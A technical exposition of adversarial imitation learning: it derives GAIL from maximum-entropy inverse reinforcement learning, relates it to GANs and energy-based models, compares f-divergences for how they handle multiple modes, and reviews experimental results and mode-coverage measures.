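Ho and Ermon's derivation begins with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost $c(s,a)$, or negative reward, that explains the expert's behaviour. The trouble is that many costs do. A cost of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed this ambiguity in 2008 with *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which prefers the most random behaviour consistent with the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its later causal version as the most popular formulation of the problem. It solves

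$$\max_c \Big( \min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] \Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c(s,a)]$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger for more random policies. For a given cost, the inner minimum finds a policy that combines low total cost with high entropy. The outer maximum selects the cost that most favours the expert over that policy.

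**Adding a penalty.** A completely free cost function would overfit a handful of recordings, so Ho and Ermon subtract a convex penalty, $\psi(c)$.

**Removing the cost.** In terms of occupancy measures, the difference between the learner's and the expert's expected costs is $\sum (\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c$. The problem is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so the minimum and maximum can change places. For a fixed policy, the maximum over costs becomes

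$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_c \; \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)$$

This is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, and it works as a measure of how far apart the two occupancy measures are. Inferring a cost and then training a policy on it therefore gives the same policy as solving

$$\min_\pi \; \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - H(\pi)$$

The cost has dropped out, so the learner can minimise the distance directly.

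Each penalty gives a different distance. A constant penalty forces an exact match, which is useless with few recordings because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of known features, with limits on the weights, gives Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature totals. This distance scales well, but it doesn't measure differences that the features don't capture.

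GAIL's penalty allows any negative cost. It averages $g(c) = -c - \log(1-e^c)$ over the expert's state-action pairs. To see what this does, write the cost as $c = \log(1-D)$, where $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes $-\log(1-D) - \log D$. When this goes into the conjugate, the two terms containing the expert's average of $\log(1-D)$ cancel, leaving

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]$$

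This is the original GAN's discriminator objective, with state-action pairs in place of images. Its maximum is the JS divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants, so GAIL solves

$$\min_\pi \; JS(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on eight of their nine tasks, so in practice they mostly minimised the divergence alone. (Their paper has the discriminator's output high for the learner. The formulas here keep it high for the expert, as in the earlier sections.)

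### The algorithm

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment, and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's pairs.
3. Give each step of the policy's runs a reward of $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to increase its total future reward.

Step 4 uses the policy gradient

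$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from that step onwards. Actions that lead to more reward become more probable. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, because these gradient estimates are noisy.

Small updates also help keep the discriminator's reward valid. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that this reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid if the policy changes too much. In the track example, the reward for being on the track falls from 1.10 to 0.74 as the learner improves. If the learner matched the pilot perfectly, $D$ would be one half throughout and every step would earn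 0.69. The discriminator would then no longer favour any action over another, and Ho and Ermon keep only the policy.

### What changes from a conditional GAN

A conditional GAN takes all its states from the recordings. In GAIL, the learner's states come from its own behaviour, so every update to the policy also changes which states the discriminator receives.

GAIL can't rely on the conditional GAN's direct gradient, which runs from the discriminator back through the action into the policy. In GAIL, an action also affects later rewards through the next state. A simulator or the real world produces that state, and the learner generally has no derivatives for either. GAIL therefore uses a policy gradient method, in which the learner tries actions and reinforces those that lead to high rewards.

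| | Behaviour cloning | Conditional GAN policy | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's training states | Recorded by the expert | Recorded by the expert | Reached by the learner |
| Training signal | Probability of the recorded action | Slope of the discriminator's output | Total future reward from the discriminator |
| What the policy must provide | Probability of an action, or a bound on it | An action that gradients can pass through | A sampled action and its log-probability |
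| Runs in the environment? | No | No | Yes |

The policy gradient needs the log-probability of each action, which a conditional GAN can't supply. GAIL policies for continuous control are therefore usually Gaussians, and a single Gaussian can't have separate peaks for steering left and right around a tree. The drone could still take different routes on different flights if small random movements early on take it to one side and the policy then keeps it there.

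The discriminator may provide no benefit if the learner can't run its policy in the environment. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) study tasks with finitely many states and a fixed length. They prove that, with one demonstration, cloning's solution is the unique best match when the learner can train only on the demonstrated states. Their proof uses the sum of absolute differences instead of the JS divergence, and they conjecture that the result holds for other adversarial methods.

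Li and colleagues also re-examined ValueDICE, an adversarial method from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) that can train from recordings alone and had beaten cloning in that setting. Cloning performed about as well once they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. ValueDICE's earlier advantage seems to have come from its own protection against overfitting.

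### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run using 17 controls. They trained the expert policies with TRPO on each task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The cloned policies had the same network architecture as GAIL's, and their training ended when the error on held-out data stopped falling.

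| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
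| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

(The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better.)

GAIL came close to the expert on most of the walking and running tasks with very little data, while cloning needed far more. Cloning did better on Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, adding a small entropy term raised GAIL's Reacher score from −67.2 to −32.4, still well short of cloning's.

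These comparisons are noisy. For the larger tasks, each figure averages 50 runs of a single trained policy. On Walker, another walking task, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, a drop that is hard to explain except by chance in training.

Ho and Ermon also ran a version of Abbeel and Ng's method with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. On Hopper, it scored 3,572 with four demonstrations, as good as the expert. On Ant, it scored −2,053, far below the −70 scored by random actions. Evidently, matching a fixed set of features was enough for Hopper but not for Ant, where the flexible discriminator accounted for GAIL's better result.

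GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the environment. Four demonstrations hold about 200 state-action pairs, while GAIL practised for 25 million steps on Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon judged this comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. They expected that starting from a cloned policy would save many of these steps, but *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) reports that such pre-training did not work.

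Later work also suggests that the way the demonstrations were sampled put cloning at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues point out that the 50 pairs in each demonstration were scattered samples from a longer run, which left gaps between the states that cloning could learn from. The walking and running tasks are also almost deterministic and start from nearly the same position each time, so a clone trained on one complete run can stay close to it. With one complete run and weight decay, cloning nearly matched the expert. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) found that 25 demonstrations were enough for cloning to solve all the tasks it considered.

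The 2016 results therefore show that GAIL can fill in states missing from the recordings, but they make cloning look worse than it is when the recordings are complete. They also provide little evidence about tasks with more randomness or more varied starting points, where a clone can't simply follow a recorded run.

### GANs, inverse reinforcement learning and energy-based models

GAIL discards its discriminator, so it leaves no explicit account of what the expert was trying to achieve. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that a small change to the discriminator makes it possible to recover the expert's cost function.

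An energy-based model gives every item $x$ a number, its energy $E(x)$, and sets its probability to $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a model of this kind, in which the items are whole trajectories $\tau$ and the energy is the total cost $c(\tau)$. The expert usually takes low-cost trajectories, and a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

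Fitting the cost function by maximum likelihood requires $Z$, a sum over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning, an algorithm that Finn, Sergey Levine and Abbeel had published earlier that year, estimates $Z$ from sampled trajectories. It trains a policy to produce varied, low-cost trajectories, reweights them to correct for how often the policy produces each one, and alternates between improving the cost function and the policy.

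That alternation already resembles a GAN. To make the two identical, Finn and colleagues start from the optimal discriminator, $p/(p+q)$. If the policy can report the probability $q(\tau)$ of its own trajectories, the discriminator doesn't have to learn that part. Only the expert's distribution remains to be learned, and the energy-based model takes its place:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}/Z}{e^{-c(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

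Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator gives the same estimate of $Z$ and the same gradient for the cost as guided cost learning. The policy's side takes one line. If the generator minimises the average of $\log(1-D) - \log D$, which combines the two generator losses from the original GAN paper, the denominators cancel:

$$\log(1-D(\tau)) - \log D(\tau) = c(\tau) + \log q(\tau) + \log Z$$

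Since $Z$ is fixed during this step, the policy minimises its expected cost minus its entropy, as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

If the pilot flies left 70% of the time and right 30%, the fitted cost of a left-hand flight is lower than that of a right-hand flight by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. That difference remains after the policy has learned to fly 70/30, when an ordinary discriminator would output one half for both routes. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) later applied the same idea to single state-action pairs, though Arenz and Neumann show that its gradients agree with those of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning only once the learner matches the expert perfectly.

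The equivalence also connects adversarial imitation with likelihood-based imitation. Fitting the cost function by maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence from the expert to the energy-based model. Training the policy then minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to that model. Finn and colleagues argue that this helps when the cost function is flexible but the policy is not. The cost function can represent every route the expert takes, while a policy too simple to do the same tends to settle on some of those routes instead of spreading probability over the space between them.

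## How the choice of divergence treats several modes

GAIL minimizes a JS divergence because of the penalty Ho and Ermon chose, and other penalties give other divergences with almost the same training loop. The choice matters most when a policy can't reproduce everything the expert does. For example, if the expert flies a drone past a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy that draws its steering from a single bell curve can't match both. The divergence then affects whether the drone always goes left or sometimes hits the trunk.

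### A family of divergences

Forward KL, reverse KL and JS all belong to a family called *f-divergences*, which compare the expert's distribution $p$ with the learner's distribution $q$ through their ratio, $u = p/q$:

$$D_f = \sum_a q(a)\, f(u(a))$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so the sum is zero when the two distributions match. Forward KL has $f(u) = u\log u$ and reverse KL has $f(u) = -\log u$. JS has $f(u) = \tfrac12\big[u\log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big]$.

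*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) independently worked out which f-divergence each of several imitation methods minimises. Both papers assign forward KL to behaviour cloning and JS to GAIL. The second adds that AIRL, the later method that recovers a reward function, minimises reverse KL, and it introduces FAIRL, a forward-KL counterpart of AIRL.

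| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Actions, in the expert's states | Forward KL |
| GAIL | Occupancy measures | JS |
| AIRL | Occupancy measures | Reverse KL |
| FAIRL | Occupancy measures | Forward KL |

Cloning and FAIRL share a divergence but apply it to different things. With occupancy measures scaled to sum to one, forward KL splits into two parts:

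$$KL(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = KL\big(\rho_E(s) \,\|\, \rho_\pi(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[KL\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Cloning minimises only a term that compares actions. FAIRL's objective adds a term that compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state. In principle, comparing the two methods therefore measures the benefit of matching states, since both use the same divergence.

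### From the ratio to a reward

All these divergences depend on the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, which equals $D/(1-D)$ when the discriminator $D$ is optimal. The logarithm of this ratio, $\ell = \log D - \log(1-D)$, is positive where the expert visits more often than the learner and negative where the learner visits more often.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists each method's reward as a function of $\ell$, including a variant of GAIL that uses $\log D$ as the reward. The last three columns below give the reward for a state-action pair that the expert visits 0.1, 1 and 10 times as often as the learner.

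| Method | Reward | A tenth | Equal | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| GAIL variant, $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −2.40 | −0.69 | −0.10 |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.23 | 0 | −23.03 |

GAIL's original reward is close to zero where the learner goes too often compared with the expert, and it rises where the learner goes too rarely. The $\log D$ variant is strongly negative where the learner goes too often and close to zero where it goes too rarely. AIRL's reward is the sum of these two rewards.

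*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) points out that these rewards correspond to their divergences only if every run has the same length. GAIL's original reward is always positive, so a walking robot whose run ends when it falls can collect more reward just by staying upright. The $\log D$ reward is always negative, which encourages the robot to end the run early.

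FAIRL's reward looks backwards because it is lowest where the expert visits most. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived it by making its average over the learner's behaviour equal minus the forward KL, but a reward with the correct average can still produce the wrong update. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the pilot goes left 70% of the time and the learner 50%. The expert-to-learner ratios are 1.4 for left and 0.6 for right, so FAIRL's reward is −0.47 for left and 0.31 for right. The average is −0.08, which equals minus the forward KL. But reinforcement learning treats the reward as fixed while it updates the policy, so the learner turns right more often when it already does so too much.

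Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, analyse the generator's update with the discriminator held fixed. For forward KL, their result corresponds to using the ratio $e^\ell$ as the reward. Here that gives 1.4 for left and 0.6 for right, which correctly moves the learner toward left. Ke and colleagues' forward-KL algorithm uses this reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues had rejected it because its average is 1 for every policy, which they took to mean that the learner could learn nothing from it. But a policy gradient depends on how the reward differs between actions, and it still differs when the average is constant. So FAIRL may not reliably reduce the divergence it was designed for, although it did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' own experiments.

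### Does JS cover modes or seek them?

A divergence is *mode-covering* if minimising it leads a limited policy to include all of the expert's modes, even if the policy then also covers the space between them. It is *mode-seeking* if the policy covers only one mode or a few. Forward KL is the standard example of a mode-covering divergence, and reverse KL of a mode-seeking one. The two 2019 papers disagree about which kind JS is, and therefore about how GAIL treats several modes.

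Ke and colleagues consider a driver who steers round an obstacle on either side, and assume that copying one side is enough to do the task. They also assume that the learner's policy is too simple, like a Gaussian of fixed width, to copy both sides without covering the space between them. The learner must then either drop a route or risk driving into the obstacle, and dropping a route is safer. Forward KL is infinite only if the learner drops a route, so minimising it leads to the unsafe policy that covers both, whereas reverse KL leads to a single route because it is infinite only if the learner enters the space between them. JS is finite for both errors, so minimising it does not rule out a crash.

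Their introduction accordingly groups JS with forward KL as mode-covering, but in their detailed argument they write that JS can be either mode-covering or mode-seeking, depending on the task, the demonstrations and where training starts.

Ghasemipour and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why adversarial methods beat cloning when demonstrations are few. The first is that the adversarial methods benefit from mode-seeking divergences, which encourage a learner to avoid unlikely trajectories even if it misses some likely ones. This suits the way they measure the quality of a learner's trajectories, which is by how likely the expert would be to produce them. They describe the divergences used by GAIL and AIRL as more mode-seeking than the forward KL that cloning minimises. The second hypothesis is that rewards usually depend more on the state than on the action, so the advantage comes from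 matching the states the expert visits.

These positions are partly compatible, since JS can be more mode-seeking than forward KL and less so than reverse KL. But the two papers describe different versions of GAIL. Ke and colleagues train with the original reward, $-\log(1-D)$. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL as training on $\log D$, and write that its reward only discourages the learner from visiting a state-action pair more often than the expert does, which is true of $\log D$ but not of the original reward.

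The difference matters because training on $\log D$ does not minimise JS. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this loss for its stronger gradient, but Shannon and colleagues prove that it also changes the divergence. The generator approximately minimises $KL(m \,\|\, p)$, where $m$ is again the midpoint. They call this the *softened reverse KL* and show that it is mode-seeking. It is infinite whenever the learner does something the expert never does. They suggest that mode-seeking helps explain why GANs trained this way often produce realistic images with little variety.

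### A test with K steering commands

A small calculation, which comes from neither 2019 paper, shows when each view of JS is right. Suppose the drone has $K$ steering commands, from hard left to hard right. The pilot uses only the two end commands, half the time each, and every command in between steers the drone into the tree. The learner can either always use one end or spread its choices evenly over all $K$ commands. A larger $K$ widens the gap between the pilot's two modes and makes spreading cause more crashes, from a third of flights at $K=3$ to half at $K=4$ and 80% at $K=10$.

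For the learner that spreads, JS is

$$\frac12\left[\log\frac{2K}{K+2} + \frac{2}{K}\log\frac{4}{K+2} + \frac{K-2}{K}\log 2\right]$$

The first term is the pilot's divergence from the midpoint, and the other two are the learner's. The table gives all four divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Learner | Forward KL | JS | Softened reverse KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end only, any $K$ | infinite | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.693 |
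| Spread, $K=3$ | 0.405 | 0.132 | infinite | infinite |
| Spread, $K=4$ | 0.693 | 0.216 | infinite | infinite |
| Spread, $K=10$ | 1.609 | 0.423 | infinite | infinite |

However wide the gap, forward KL is lower for the learner that spreads, and reverse KL is lower for the learner that uses one end. With JS, the learner that spreads has the lower divergence at $K=3$, the two learners tie exactly at $K=4$, and the learner that uses one end has the lower divergence for any larger $K$.

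Ke and colleagues are right about JS when the gap is narrow, and Ghasemipour and colleagues are right when it is wide. If GAIL means training on $\log D$, Ghasemipour and colleagues' description holds at every $K$, because the softened reverse KL is infinite for any learner that spreads.

The tie at $K=4$ depends on the two policies allowed here. With a Gaussian policy, the tie would fall at a different point, depending on the width of its bell curve relative to the gap. The calculation also assumes that training finds the lowest value, but in practice it may stop at a local minimum.

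### When the learner can match the expert

All these differences disappear if the learner can also use each end half the time, because it then matches the pilot exactly and every f-divergence is zero. Arenz and Neumann note that in imitation generally, all the divergences have the same best solution if the learner can match the expert's distribution. They add that exact matching is often impossible in practice, commonly because the policy is a Gaussian.

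The choice of divergence also matters little when the learner nearly matches the expert. Shannon and colleagues note that when $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal, all f-divergences are approximately the same up to a constant factor. The choice matters most when the learner is far from the expert, either because training has just begun or because the policy is too simple to get closer.

Reverse KL can produce varied behaviour if the policy is able to match the target. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a reverse-KL method to train policies to match hand-drawn distributions of states. A moving point learned to trace a spiral and an infinity sign, and a simulated arm learned to push a block all around a region of a table. One run can pass through many parts of these targets, so a policy can cover them without several peaks in its action distribution. But Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that if a hand-drawn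 target consists of separate regions, the policy may have trouble finding them all.

Even a flexible policy can fail to keep several modes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the fine-tuning of language models with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty is small, the ideal result keeps all the original model's valid answers in their original proportions. A network can easily learn to give one valid answer every time, but to keep the proportions it must coordinate its probabilities at every point where answers diverge. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that a network that can't do this will tend towards a single answer when trained under reverse KL.

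Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, make a similar argument about image generators. They replaced reward maximisation, which they link to reverse KL, with an objective related to forward KL. Their images were 9.1% more diverse on average than those from the best earlier methods.

Forward KL does not guarantee that a policy keeps several modes. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that cloned robot policies often concentrate on one mode per observation, even when the demonstrator uses several. The paper attributes this to training data that pair each observation with a single mode. Forward KL penalises a learner for dropping a mode only if the data contain that mode in the same state or a nearby state.

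A learner can also match the pilot's occupancy measure exactly and still behave differently. Suppose the pilot passes two trees in a row, either both on the left or both on the right, and returns to the same position and speed between them. A learner that picks a side at random at each tree visits every state-action pair as often as the pilot does, so every f-divergence between their occupancy measures is zero. Yet half of the learner's flights switch sides, which the pilot never does, and the forward KL between whole flights is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Ke and colleagues prove that an f-divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the same divergence between trajectories.

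### Ke and colleagues' experiments

Ke and colleagues first tested their argument on a one-step problem with three actions. The expert chooses actions *a* and *b* equally often and never chooses *c*. The learner can use one of three policies: always *a*, always *b*, or a mixture that chooses *a* 28% of the time, *b* 28% and *c* 44%. They computed the exact divergence between each policy and the expert, then selected the policy with the lowest value. Minimizing reverse KL gave a single-action policy, while minimizing forward KL or JS gave the mixture.

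JS only narrowly favours the mixture, with a value of 0.184 against 0.216 for a single action on these definitions. The mixture chooses *c* 44% of the time. At 50% the two JS values would tie, as they do with four steering commands, and at 51% JS would select a single action. Ke and colleagues also varied this share and found that JS lies between the two KL divergences.

The second test was a 3-by-3 grid with an undesirable square in the middle. The agent's moves were noisy, and the demonstrations had several modes. The best policy under reverse KL again followed a single mode, while the best under forward KL or JS interpolated between modes. Training by policy gradient gave the same pattern on both problems as checking every policy.

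Ke and colleagues also checked how well samples can estimate each divergence. Among the policies that looked best, the estimates for forward KL and JS were often far below the true values. One reason is that an estimate based on the learner's samples can't include an action the learner never takes, so it can miss forward KL's infinite penalty for dropping a mode. In practice, a method may therefore not minimise the divergence it was derived to minimise.

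Their larger tests used six simulated control tasks, including Ant, Hopper and Humanoid. Reverse KL earned higher rewards than JS on three tasks and similar rewards on the others. Both algorithms tended to get stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed in the task's true reward, with a weight of 20%, to make them converge. But the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning policy with only one mode, so these runs could not test the argument about several modes. The evidence that JS interpolates unsafely therefore comes from the two small problems.

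### Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments

Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of matching states. They trained experts by reinforcement learning on four simulated movement tasks and recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories from each, keeping every twentieth step. They then trained cloning, AIRL and FAIRL with the same policy architecture, three times per setting. FAIRL uses forward KL, so it should lose the adversarial methods' advantage if that advantage came from mode-seeking, but do about as well as AIRL if it came from matching states.

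| Method | Trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | see below | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

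(The figures are average total rewards when each policy takes its most probable action.)

AIRL and FAIRL scored about the same, and both far outscored cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the states the expert visits accounts for most of the advantage over cloning. They considered the mode-seeking hypothesis neither supported nor refuted, because testing it would require an expert with several modes. They left GAIL out of this comparison, so their description of GAIL as more mode-seeking remained untested.

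The scores fit their conclusion, but three features of the experiment weaken it. Keeping only every twentieth step puts cloning at a disadvantage, as in Ho and Ermon's experiments. Cloning's scores are also erratic, with worse results on Walker from 32 trajectories than from 4. And if FAIRL's updates don't reliably reduce forward KL, the comparison changes more than the states being matched.

DAgger offers some independent support. It also minimises forward KL on actions, but in states the learner reaches. It did at least as well as both adversarial methods on nearly every task. However, the expert labelled 8,000 new steps in each of DAgger's 200 rounds, while 32 thinned-out trajectories contain roughly 1,600 steps. DAgger's high scores may be due as much to the extra labels as to the choice of states.

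FAIRL was also harder to tune. Ghasemipour and colleagues searched 16 settings for each method, task and number of trajectories, and found that AIRL did well on Ant over a wider range of them. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the other three in an initial experiment by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 120,000 agents. They suspect its exponential term is the cause. Even with $\ell$ limited to 10, as in Ghasemipour and colleagues' runs, FAIRL's reward can reach about −220,000.

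Other comparisons on similar benchmarks also found little difference between JS and reverse KL. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, reports a negligible difference in performance between AIRL and GAIL. This is expected if the expert has one main way of moving and the policy can copy it closely.

In Orsini and colleagues' main experiment, AIRL's reward did best on the tasks with demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents, once they had corrected for the length of runs. GAIL's original reward did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail. The divergence could be part of the reason, since people may vary their approach more than a trained program does, and GAIL's JS divergence is less mode-seeking than AIRL's reverse KL. But human demonstrations also differ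 from a program's in other ways, and the experiment measured how well the policies did the tasks, not how many of the demonstrators' approaches they reproduced.

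## Mode coverage measured, and ways to improve it

A learner can fail to reproduce both of the pilot's routes past the tree through mode averaging, where it steers between them and hits the trunk, or mode collapse, where it always passes on the same side. A collapsed policy still gets the drone past the tree, but it is a poor model of how the pilot flies. The policy in Adversarial Behavioral Cloning gives only one action per state, so it collapses by design.

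Papers sometimes conflate dropping modes with blending them. *IMLE Policy* (Rana, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says that a rival method "collapses modes, producing averaged and unimodal trajectories". *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that GAIL captures only a subset of the expert's behaviours, and cites two papers as support. The first, *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), trained GAIL on human drivers who overtook another car on either side. The learned policy blended the two behaviours rather than dropping one. It overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. The second, *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017), reports that GAIL blended different walking styles and also showed much less diversity, but its evidence for the loss of diversity is a video. Neither paper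 counts the modes that GAIL dropped.

### Four measures

In *EBGAN-MDN*, Li, Barth and colleagues (2025) measure mode coverage in two ways, both of which require a list of the correct modes. For each test input, they draw ten samples from the model and count a mode as captured if at least one sample lands within a set tolerance of it. *Average modes captured* is the mean number of modes captured per input. *Total mode coverage* is the share of inputs for which the samples capture every mode.

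Neither measure captures proportions or penalises bad samples. If the pilot goes right half the time and the learner only 30% of the time, ten samples from the learner will still include a right turn 97% of the time. Commands that hit the tree don't worsen the result as long as other samples land on the modes.

*Behaviour entropy* comes from Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*. It takes a list $B$ of distinct behaviours, such as passing on the left and passing on the right, and measures how evenly the policy's runs are spread over them:

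$$H = -\sum_{\beta \in B} \pi(\beta) \log_{|B|} \pi(\beta)$$

The result is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it does everything on the list equally often. Jia and colleagues collected about the same number of demonstrations of each behaviour, so on their tasks a score of 1 means the policy matches the demonstrated mix. If a pilot goes left 70% of the time and right the other 30%, a faithful copy would score 0.88, and a copy that scored 1 would be going left too rarely.

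A policy can also score 1 by always going left from one starting state and always right from another. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy for each starting state and average the results. This *conditional behaviour entropy* is 0 for such a policy.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the learner's distribution into the expert's. Unlike the KL and JS divergences, it depends on how far apart the actions are. Here are the measures for the three-button drone, with a pilot who goes left (−1) and right (+1) equally often:

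| Learner | Modes captured | Behaviour entropy | Wasserstein distance | Flights that crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, half each | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Left, straight or right, a third each | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Always straight | 0 | none | 1 | 100% |

(Modes captured assumes plenty of samples. The entropy counts only flights that pass the tree.)

The Wasserstein distance is the same for the drone that always goes left and the one that always crashes, because half the probability has to move two units for the first and all of it has to move one unit for the second. Modes captured and entropy distinguish these two drones, but the drone that crashes on a third of its flights still gets a perfect score on both measures. A coverage score should therefore be reported with a success rate.

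### A conditional GAN on two toy problems

Li, Barth and colleagues tested a conditional GAN on two problems where the correct outputs are known exactly. In the first, each input $c$ between −1 and 1 has two correct outputs, $+\sqrt{0.01+c^2}$ and $-\sqrt{0.01+c^2}$, which are at least 0.2 apart. As in real demonstrations, each of the 500 training inputs came with only one of its two outputs, picked at random, plus a little noise. In the second, the correct outputs are $c$, $-c$ and 0, which form three lines crossing at the origin.

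They compared the conditional GAN with five other models:

- a network trained on squared error;
- a mixture density network;
- implicit behaviour cloning, which learns a low energy for demonstrated pairs and a high energy for others, then searches for a low-energy output when it has to act;
- an energy-based GAN (EBGAN), in which a similar energy network replaces the discriminator and the generator learns to produce low-energy outputs;
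- their own EBGAN-MDN, whose generator is a mixture density network.

The EBGAN-MDN generator minimises

$$E(c, \hat{x}) - \log \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a generated output, $x$ is the recorded one, and $\pi_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the weight, centre and spread of each bell curve. The second term is the ordinary likelihood loss of a mixture density network, so the method is half adversarial and half likelihood-based.

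| Model | Total coverage, two modes | Modes captured (of 2) | Total coverage, three modes | Modes captured (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0% | 0.03 | 6.0% | 1.09 |
| Conditional GAN | 65.0% ± 37.6 | 1.64 | 9.2% ± 2.1 | 1.43 |
| EBGAN | 0.0% | 0.99 | 6.4% ± 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Implicit cloning | 76.8% ± 3.3 | 1.77 | 55.2% ± 3.9 | 2.49 |
| Mixture density network | 98.8% ± 1.2 | 1.99 | 95.8% ± 1.2 | 2.96 |
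| EBGAN-MDN | 99.4% ± 0.8 | 1.99 | 86.4% ± 16.8 | 2.81 |

(Means and standard deviations over five training runs, with a tolerance of 0.07.)

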